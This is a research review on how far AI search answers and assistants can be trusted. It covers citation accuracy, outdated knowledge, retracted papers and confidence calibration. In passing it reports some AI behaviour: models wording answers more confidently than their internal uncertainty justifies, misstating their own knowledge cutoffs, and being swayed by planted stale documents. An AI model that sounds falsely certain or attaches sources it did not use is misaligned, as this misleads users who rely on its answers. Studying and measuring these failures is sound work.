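| Text to be checked | Statements, about 7 per overview | Single facts, about 13 per overview across all topics |
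| Pages compared with it | Those cited for that statement | All pages cited anywhere in the overview |
| Judge | HallOumi, corrected using 100 human labels | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Supported | 56.7% of cited statements | 94.8% of claims |

The choice of pages to check seems especially important. If a statement about aspirin links to the wrong page but another page in the overview's list supports it, the statement passes the test used by Xu and colleagues and fails the stricter one. The stricter test is closer to what a reader finds by following the link next to the claim, though the broader test is better for finding out whether the information came from the sources at all. The questions matter too, since support in the health study fell somewhat as the questions became more complex. Running both tests on the same overviews would show how much each difference contributes.

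### Answers about the news

In a similar test, journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and other members on the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which covered 22 media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages.

The EBU (2025) reported in October that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. These are percentages of answers, so they are not comparable with the percentages of claims in the Google audits.

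Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. The overall figure of 31% therefore does not describe any of the four assistants well. If all four answered the same number of questions, the three other than Gemini averaged about 17%.

ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study in February 2025 to 37% in the later test. The 37% figure presumably covers only the BBC's part of that test, since the overall share was 45%. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to the German broadcaster DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The 2025 results are now a year old, so they are a poor guide to how any one of these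 products performs today.

### Finding sources after writing the answer

A system can write an answer from memory and then search for pages to cite. The search tends to find pages on the right subject, but they may not contain the claim. Even when they do, the citation gives a false impression of where the claim came from.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a page that confirms it. That citation is correct but not faithful. A model that picks citations by matching words might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

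Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They asked it questions and gave it five retrieved documents for each. They then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave the model no new reason to cite that document.

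When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant without citing it, and 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else. This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words. The paper's summary describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, but that figure comes from a test of one older model with planted phrases, so it does not show how common such citations are in ordinary answers.

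A reader who only wants to verify a single claim can use any correct citation, even an unfaithful one, where the model did not rely on the cited document. Faithfulness matters more when the documents disagree with the model's memory, for example because a rule has changed. A model that answers from memory will then give the old rule, even if its search results contain the new one.

### Claims and citations that separate along the way

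Deep research agents pass information through several steps, each of which can introduce errors. In a typical system, one component searches the web and summarises pages, a second turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared each component's input with its output in three openly available systems on 20 research tasks. GPT-5 mini classified the errors, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

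Merging several pages appears to be especially risky. Suppose one page describes a trial with 400 patients, and another describes a smaller trial in which a drug cut headaches by a third. A summary might combine these into the claim that the drug cut headaches by a third in a trial with 400 patients, and cite both pages. Each page supports part of that claim, but neither describes a trial of that size with that result.

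In MS-Agent, one of the three systems, the search component summarised one page at a time and made mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences. The search component of Nvidia's AI-Q summarised all the pages from a search together and made mistakes in 62.0%. The two systems use different models, so summarising pages together may not explain the whole difference. But when AI-Q's search component copied passages from single pages, only 3.8% of the passages had a problem.

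Citations also go missing when the orchestrator writes the report. It may use a note that never had a source, leave out the citation, or cite only one of the pages needed to support a claim. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited an internal note by number instead of a web source, and readers cannot see those notes.

| System | Citation recall of final reports | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were invented content |
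|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in the AI-Q and MS-Agent reports were therefore citation errors, and the orchestrator had some basis for what it wrote. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, usually failed by attaching an invented statistic to a real source.

The orchestrator's share in the middle column is probably too high. Hirsch and colleagues traced each error backwards from the final report and stopped at the first component that had made a mistake. If the orchestrator dropped a citation from a sentence that an earlier component had got wrong, they counted only the orchestrator's mistake.

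### Weak sources

A claim can be supported by its cited source and still be false if the source is wrong. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims on subjects that attract misinformation, such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine, then looked up the cited websites in a database of credibility ratings.

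| Assistant | Low-credibility share of rated sources | Average sources per conversation | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| Perplexity | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |

Even when an assistant has a low share in the first column, many of its conversations can include a disinformation site if it cites many sources. About one in fifty of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but because it cited 20 sources per conversation, roughly one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, and the researchers linked roughly three-quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets. An assistant may cite such a site to refute it, so these numbers do not measure how often the assistants repeated the propaganda.

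GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode in only 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 0.4% of its rated sources had low credibility, compared with 2.2% in the others. GPT-5 selected the mode automatically, so the questions in the two groups may have differed.

Google's overviews usually cite respectable sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that health overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results contained more pages from government and academic health services. The overviews' sources scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, but the differences were small. Xu and colleagues found that, for trending searches, the sites cited in overviews were more credible than the first page of results as a whole and slightly less credible than its top three links. Better sources would therefore not solve most of the problem in these overviews.

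### What citations do to readers

Citations can persuade readers who never check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website, which returned short ChatGPT answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a Google search had found for the answer, and others saw random links from earlier participants' questions. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

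Ding and colleagues report that answers with citations received significantly higher trust ratings than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This increase disappeared when participants checked a random citation. They then gave the answer an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

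Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), although 42% of participants checked at least once. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so participants presumably read the cited pages even less often. People who checked also trusted the answers less, but the experiment cannot show whether checking reduced their trust or whether doubtful people were more likely to check.

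The "relevant" links were attached after ChatGPT had written the answer, and the researchers did not test whether they supported it. People who trusted those links were therefore trusting pages known only to be on roughly the right subject.

In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The share of answers that anyone checks could be much smaller, since those users may not click through every time. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

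An assistant might encourage users to check its sources by admitting doubt. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave participants quiz questions and a chatbot's answers, some of which began with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source in 70% of trials with that phrase and 30% of trials without it. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

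This pilot study had only six participants, so it justifies a larger experiment but little more. The phrase also had a modest effect on what people finally believed, reducing acceptance from 60% to 50% when the source was unrelated and from 63% to 57% when it matched. The researchers made half of the answers wrong whether or not the source matched, so a participant who rejected every answer with an unrelated source would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones.

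### Two fixes for a research agent

Hirsch and colleagues used their error counts to make two changes to AI-Q and tested them separately on 50 research tasks. The first gave the orchestrator passages copied directly from web pages instead of another component's notes. The second added an instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
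|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Copied passages replace notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for some of the gain, although using the same tasks for every version makes the comparison fairer. The copied passages also raised precision by 6.5 points. Encouragingly, neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports, whereas Bing Chat's copying in 2023 was associated with less helpful answers. Here the orchestrator worked from copied text but still wrote the report in its own words.

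The one-sentence instruction is the simpler of the two changes, and it improved recall about as much as the other. With the instruction, the orchestrator still caused 77.0% of the remaining errors, down from 84.7%. With either change, about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation still lacked one that supported them.

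## Answers that are out of date

A citation can support a claim that is no longer true. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Bình Dương province became part of Ho Chi Minh City, so a web page that correctly gave a shop's address as Bình Dương in June was out of date in July.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 language models on the new map. At least 20 had learned about the reform, but most of those still answered ordinary questions from the old map. Retraining on newer data can help a model that has not learned the new fact, but these models had already learned it.

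### Stated and measured cutoffs

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in mid-2026 with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Earlier models often had a longer gap between cutoff and release.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) checked developers' stated cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. The researchers chose events that were hard to predict, such as an actor's death, and told the models to reply "I don't know" instead of speculating. Another model graded the answers, and they used a statistical method to find dates after which the scores dropped.

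| Model | Release | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
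| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For GPT-4o, the stated cutoff, the date its scores dropped and the date it gave when asked all agree. But gpt-oss-120b's scores dropped ten months before its stated cutoff, and the date it gave when asked was nearly three years too early. It could hardly know about events after the drop, yet it declined only 32% of questions about them, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.

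Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops were trained in separate phases. That may be right, but at least 13 models from nine companies had a drop in February 2023. That drop seems more likely to have a shared cause, such as harder questions from that month onwards or a change in the web data that all the companies use.

### Why old versions outnumber new ones

Training data can contain a new version of a page and many old ones. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) studied this in an earlier generation of models by collecting monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicted best. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was in 2019.

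Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New crawls of the web pick up a lot of old text, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software developers use to remove duplicates also misses many versions of an article that differ only slightly, so the old versions stay in the collection. In contrast, models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes the same copy of Wikipedia three times, had an effective cutoff that matched the date of that copy.

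Training data also contains less text about recent developments, because people keep writing about an event for years. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 for the titles of medical reviews. The earliest reviews were mentioned most, and mentions fell almost steadily for later ones. This could explain why Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that models' accuracy declined gradually for newer clinical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff.

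Suppose Ana Reyes directed a museum for nine years, and 100 web pages named her as director each year. Jonas Lind then took over, and 100 pages named him before the cutoff. The training data contain 900 pages naming Reyes and 100 naming Lind. A model that reproduced these proportions would give "Reyes" a probability of 90%. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, the answer is "Reyes" every time. At 100 pages a year, it would take another eight years for as many pages to name Lind as Reyes.

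A date in the question can change the result. Suppose 60 of the pages naming Lind mention 2026, and so do 15 of the old pages naming Reyes, because some websites update the year at the bottom of every page. For a question about 2026, Lind then has 60 of the 75 matching pages, or 80%. Real models do more than count pages, and an article announcing that Lind has replaced Reyes may affect the answer more than a passing mention. But most sentences about a museum's director do not indicate when they were true, and pretraining does not sort facts by date.

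Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small pretrained models on 8,746 changes of office, such as a company's new chief executive or a country's new head of state. When a model could produce the newer name, it still preferred the older one by default in 4–10% of cases. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer name in 61–81% of those cases.

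Users don't usually state the date when they ask a question, so unless the surrounding software supplies it, a model can only infer the date from its training data.

### Tests of changing facts

In 2023, Tu Vu and colleagues introduced FreshQA, an early test of up-to-date knowledge with 600 human-written questions on mixed topics. Some newer tests also store the answer that used to be right, so graders can distinguish an outdated answer from other mistakes.

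Phan and Nguyen tested models on Vietnam's 2025 provincial reform by giving them an old address and asking which province it was in. Other versions of the question began with "as of" followed by a post-reform month, or with "after the 2025 reorganisation". They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the relevant addresses when the question mentioned the reorganisation.

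Of the 20 models that had knowledge of the reform, 14 gave only the new province for at most 11% of addresses when the question had no date. When the question included "as of" and a month, six of the 20 got every address right. A test without dates would therefore have classed most of these models as lacking that knowledge.

One weakness of the design is that someone who names an abolished district might want the old province. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names, without the district. For names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 named the new province first in 85–93% of their answers. So DeepSeek's model seems to default to the old provinces, while the two Claude models were probably responding to the old address in the question.

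Multiple-choice tests may understate how often models give outdated answers. On evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark cited by Phan and Nguyen, models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words.

### Why search does not always help

A model has to recognise that a question needs a search. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, asked six older models to sort 4,031 questions into 12 categories, from "within an hour" to "never", by how soon the answer was likely to change. Without examples to follow, the best model chose the expected category 40% of the time. The best score for choosing either that category or one next to it was 76%.

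The expected categories came from another language model, and people agreed with them only 76% of the time, so some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. Some questions also have no fixed category. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but stays the same for years between them.

A model that is given a tool may not use it. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returned the current date. With reasoning off, five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time.

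A search can also return outdated pages. These are harder to spot than the dead links described in an earlier section, because they load normally and may look reliable.

The model then has to choose between the page and its memory. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early study of this conflict, showed that incorrect documents could override correct answers. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested documents that had once been correct. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms, such as treatments that official guidance no longer recommends. They took the questions each model answered correctly from memory, added one outdated document and asked again.

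A Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model 37% when the document had only a neutral heading that gave its year. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%. These higher rates partly reflect the models following that instruction. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, switched to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions, presumably with the same instruction.

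A real search usually returns several pages, and the current one may be among them. According to *HoH* (2025), adding outdated text reduced the performance of mainstream models by at least 20%, even when they also had the current information. In Phan and Nguyen's more recent tests, results varied with what the model already knew. Given old and new passages from the same type of source, seven small models that had not learned about the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, while five models that knew about it did so 0–5% of the time. The second group also included larger models, so knowledge of the reform may not explain the whole difference. If it explains much of the difference, search is least reliable for facts the model hasn't learned, which are the ones it most needs to look up.

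### Superseded functions in code

Programmers use libraries of ready-made functions, and each new version of a library may add, change or remove some. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5–10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. The gap was widest for the most recent versions.

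Many projects stay on an older version of a library for years, so the newest function is not always the right one. A model therefore has to match functions to library versions. But giving the models the version a project used made no measurable difference. Adding a description of the function from its documentation raised accuracy by 10–20 points, though some of the gain probably came from making clear which function the task required.

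Outdated code often still runs, so no error message prompts the model to look anything up. Cipollone and colleagues give this as a reason for testing models without tools, even though coding assistants usually have them. A search can also fail. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), another test of version-specific code, describes an assistant with web search that still could not complete a task requiring a Bessel function. Newer versions of PyTorch include the function, but a project on an older version has to get it from SciPy.

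In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models a short note about each of 270 library updates and asked for working code. On average, 75% of the programs used the update at least partly, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, 66% ran. Ashik and colleagues attribute the failures to conflict between the notes and the models' memory, but such conflict can explain only some of the failures. Of the 270 updates, 97 added new functions, with no old version for the notes to conflict with, and a short note may leave out details that the program needs.

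### Changed medical guidance

Guan and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had replaced earlier ones. Each question gave the year of the newer guideline. The options were the newer recommendation, the outdated recommendation, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose the two other wrong options only 2.9% of the time combined, so about five in six of the wrong recommendations it chose were outdated. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B chose the outdated recommendation 25.3% of the time and the other wrong options 14.0%, which suggests more guessing.

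The researchers then changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, and accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. A model that has settled on one recommendation and mostly ignores the year would behave this way, even if old facts dominate its training data. The weakness matters to a doctor or lawyer who wants to know whether a treatment given in 2018 followed the guidance of the time.

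Vladika and colleagues tested language models on questions from Cochrane reviews, which sometimes reach a new conclusion when researchers update them. For example, a 2011 review could not determine whether long-term antibiotics prevented repeat urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update found that they may reduce the risk. On 512 questions whose conclusion had changed, eight models from 2023 to early 2025 gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time.

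That result is weaker than it looks, because the models chose between three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) and random guessing would produce the outdated one a third of the time. The models may have contained little information about these questions in either version.

Giving a model the right guideline can help a lot. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports a test of GPT-4 conducted days after the World Health Organization updated its hepatitis B guideline in 2024. Giving the model the new text raised its agreement with the guideline from 51% to 91%, although the test had only five cases. Finding the right text is harder, and when Guan and colleagues gave models search tools, the effect on accuracy ranged from a 3% loss to a 14% gain.

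### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously flawed. The original paper may already have spread through copies, news stories and citations in other papers, while the retraction may be only a short notice and a label on the journal's page. A language model's training data can therefore include the findings many times and the retraction rarely or never.

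Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models wrongly said that 82–88% of them had not been retracted. They very rarely made the opposite mistake, with 28 false claims of retraction in a comparison set of 34,070 sound papers. A model's claim that a paper has not been retracted is therefore very weak evidence, while a claim that it has been retracted is a good reason to check, even though the models' explanations were often wrong.

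Models also fail to mention retractions when nobody asks about them. In a 2025 study, researchers asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or flagged with concerns. Library Learning Space's *Study finds the chatbot doesn’t acknowledge concerns with problematic studies* (2025) reports that the model assessed each paper 30 times, for 6,510 reports in total. None mentioned the retractions, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. The model rated 190 of the papers highly, and well over half the time it judged long-disproven statements from some of them to be true.

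In 2025, web access and specialist software did not reliably prevent out-of-date answers. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, relevant articles and a summary, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers.

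Three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not manage this for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on databases that are slow to add new retractions. SciSpace included eight of the 15 retracted papers in its topic overviews without a warning, while Microsoft Copilot included two.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots questions based on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's count may be low because it failed to find the papers.

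Chatbots are not a good way to screen a reference list for retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications. The chatbots missed retractions and gave different results for the same prompt. Software that looks up each paper in an up-to-date database of retractions would avoid relying on a model's judgement.

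### Comparing the remedies

Giving the model the date is the easiest remedy, but where the date appears matters. Many products put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen compared this with adding "as of" and a date to the question. They asked about 80 wards whose province had changed, without naming the old province.

| Position of the date | Answers giving only the old province, reasoning off | Answers giving only the old province, reasoning on |
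|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, less for four others |
| "As of" and a date in the question | 10–86% for 7 of 8 models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for 7 of 8 models |

One explanation is that models read a date in the system prompt as the time of the conversation, and a date in the question as the period the answer should describe. A user can therefore add "as of December 2026" to the question. However, this wording led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to place unchanged wards in neighbouring provinces, which lowered their accuracy on those wards by about 20 points. Adding a date also does not help when the model never learned the relevant fact.

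Retraining can supply new facts, but it is expensive, and training an existing model on new data can damage its existing knowledge. It also does not guarantee that the model will use the new facts. Among 13 Claude models, the four oldest had no information about the Vietnamese reform, while the nine newer ones did. Yet when the question had no date, seven of those nine each gave only the new province for at most 10% of old addresses. The other two, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did so for just over half, so the newest models may be improving.

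Editing is meant to change a stored fact without retraining the whole model, but one change can affect many other facts. For example, an edit that records Bình Dương's merger into Ho Chi Minh City should also change the address of every ward in the old province. Even ordinary training often fails to make these connections. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer gave the new province for 68–84% of the wards in the test, but the new ward name for at most 4%.

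Hossain and colleagues temporarily adjusted a model's internal activity while it answered. This recovered the newer fact in 29–62% of the cases where the model was known to hold both versions. A random adjustment of the same size did so in 18–31%, and adding a date to the prompt worked better than either. The researchers also could not reliably detect which questions needed the adjustment, so they present it as a way to study models, not as a remedy.

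Search is the only one of these remedies that can provide a fact from last week. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, models given up-to-date documents followed them in 97–100% of trials. When newer results were ranked higher, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6–10.0 percentage points, but this ranking helped little when dates were missing and could backfire when they were wrong. Even the newest page may not apply, since a blog post from this month may repeat a rule that ended last year.

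Telling models when information stopped applying worked much better than telling them when it was written. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two dates for the question, one before the guidance changed and one after. Given only the dates, the models seldom changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen-72B changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Publishers could add such end dates to guidelines and laws, but someone has to record them, and most web pages lack them.

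An answer can also include a note on how old its information is. A general note such as "as of my last update" is reliable only if the model has its own cutoff right, and gpt-oss-120b was wrong about its cutoff by years. A note about the specific fact is more useful, and Claude Fable 5.1 often gave the old province and then added that it had since merged into another. A person reading that answer would learn the current province, but software that copied only the first province named into a database would store the old one.

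## Wording that is more confident than the answer deserves

A wrong answer does less harm when its wording warns the reader that it may be wrong. Suppose a chatbot writes that the invented Skerrin Point lighthouse "certainly began service in 1874". A researcher asks it the same question 20 more times and gets 1874 in 12 replies and other years in the rest. The model's internal confidence, measured by how often its answers agree, is 60%, but the word "certainly" expresses a confidence close to 100%. A reader who has caught chatbots making mistakes before might be 85% confident that the date is right.

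A model's internal confidence may have little to do with its accuracy. Even when it is a good guide, the model may word every answer the same way. A reader can also misjudge how much confidence a well-chosen phrase expresses.

Besides repeated answers, researchers use token probabilities to measure a model's internal confidence. These are the probabilities the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. Researchers also measure expressed confidence by asking the model to state how confident it is as a percentage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating token probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other.

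### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far confidence is from accuracy. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

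Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of groups and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$. The average confidence in that group is $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of its answers that are right. For 100 answers in three groups, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Gap | Share of all answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
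| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 15 points | 3.0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 13.5 percentage points, or 0.135. The model was overconfident at 95% and 70% confidence but underconfident at 50%. Its overall confidence (78.5%) exceeds its overall accuracy (71%) by only 7.5 points because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out.

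A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, like the model in the first section that always reported 50%. Researchers measure this separation with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC in the example above is about 0.60, counting ties as half.

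### Whether the words follow internal confidence

An early test of expressed against internal confidence comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They put factual questions to five models of the time: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Gemini. For each answer, they collected 20 more from the same model and defined internal confidence as the share that did not contradict the original. A judge model then estimated how likely a reader would think the answer was, going by the wording alone. They called this the answer's decisiveness. For an answer with a single claim, the score is

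$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = 1 - |\mathrm{decisiveness} - \mathrm{confidence}|$$

If the lighthouse answer has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.6, it scores 0.6. "I think it was 1874, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.6 and score 1, even though the date is wrong.

To compare models fairly, the researchers averaged the scores evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because none of them hedged. When prompted to hedge, the models hedged some answers, but often the wrong ones, and the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets. *MetaFaith* (2025) later reported that models tended to sound more certain than their internal confidence justified, whether or not they were prompted to express uncertainty.

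These scores depend on how people understand hedges. A model might use "perhaps" in its own way, for example only when it is 80% confident, and a reader who knew this could still learn something from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility in May with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, they again used repeated answers to calculate the average internal confidence behind each hedge. They then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new answers containing the same hedge.

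| Model | Average error on the same kind of question | Average error on other kinds of question | Relative spread between hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On other kinds of question, predictions for GPT-5 were off by an average of 26 percentage points, so learning what its "probably" means in one subject would be a poor guide to what it means in another. Predictions for Gemini 3.1 Pro were much more accurate, but the last column suggests this is because its hedges all stand for similar levels of internal confidence. The column gives the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence divided by the mean, which is only 0.08 for this model. Levels this similar are easy to predict, but they also mean that a reader learns little from whether the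 model writes "possibly" or "almost certainly".

Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly stable order across question sets, but much of this stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. In these models, the presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice of hedge.

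### Results in other languages

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026), Terranova, Birch and Ross compared the three kinds of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They tested 23 versions of freely downloadable models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. To learn how readers interpret hedges, they asked native speakers to give a lower and upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think it was to be right.

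Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges. The percentages that models stated were the worst calibrated and tended to be multiples of five. Some confidence values were below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

Hedges became better calibrated than token probabilities when models with 8 to 12 billion parameters had to write their own answers without seeing the options. Both did very poorly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for token probabilities. The order likely changed because the probability of a written answer depends partly on how natural the phrasing is. Most questions to chatbots are open-ended, so the good multiple-choice results are weak evidence of calibration in ordinary use.

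English had the best calibration overall, although its lead over French was not statistically significant. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a larger calibration problem in African languages. On one multiple-choice test in those languages, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal.

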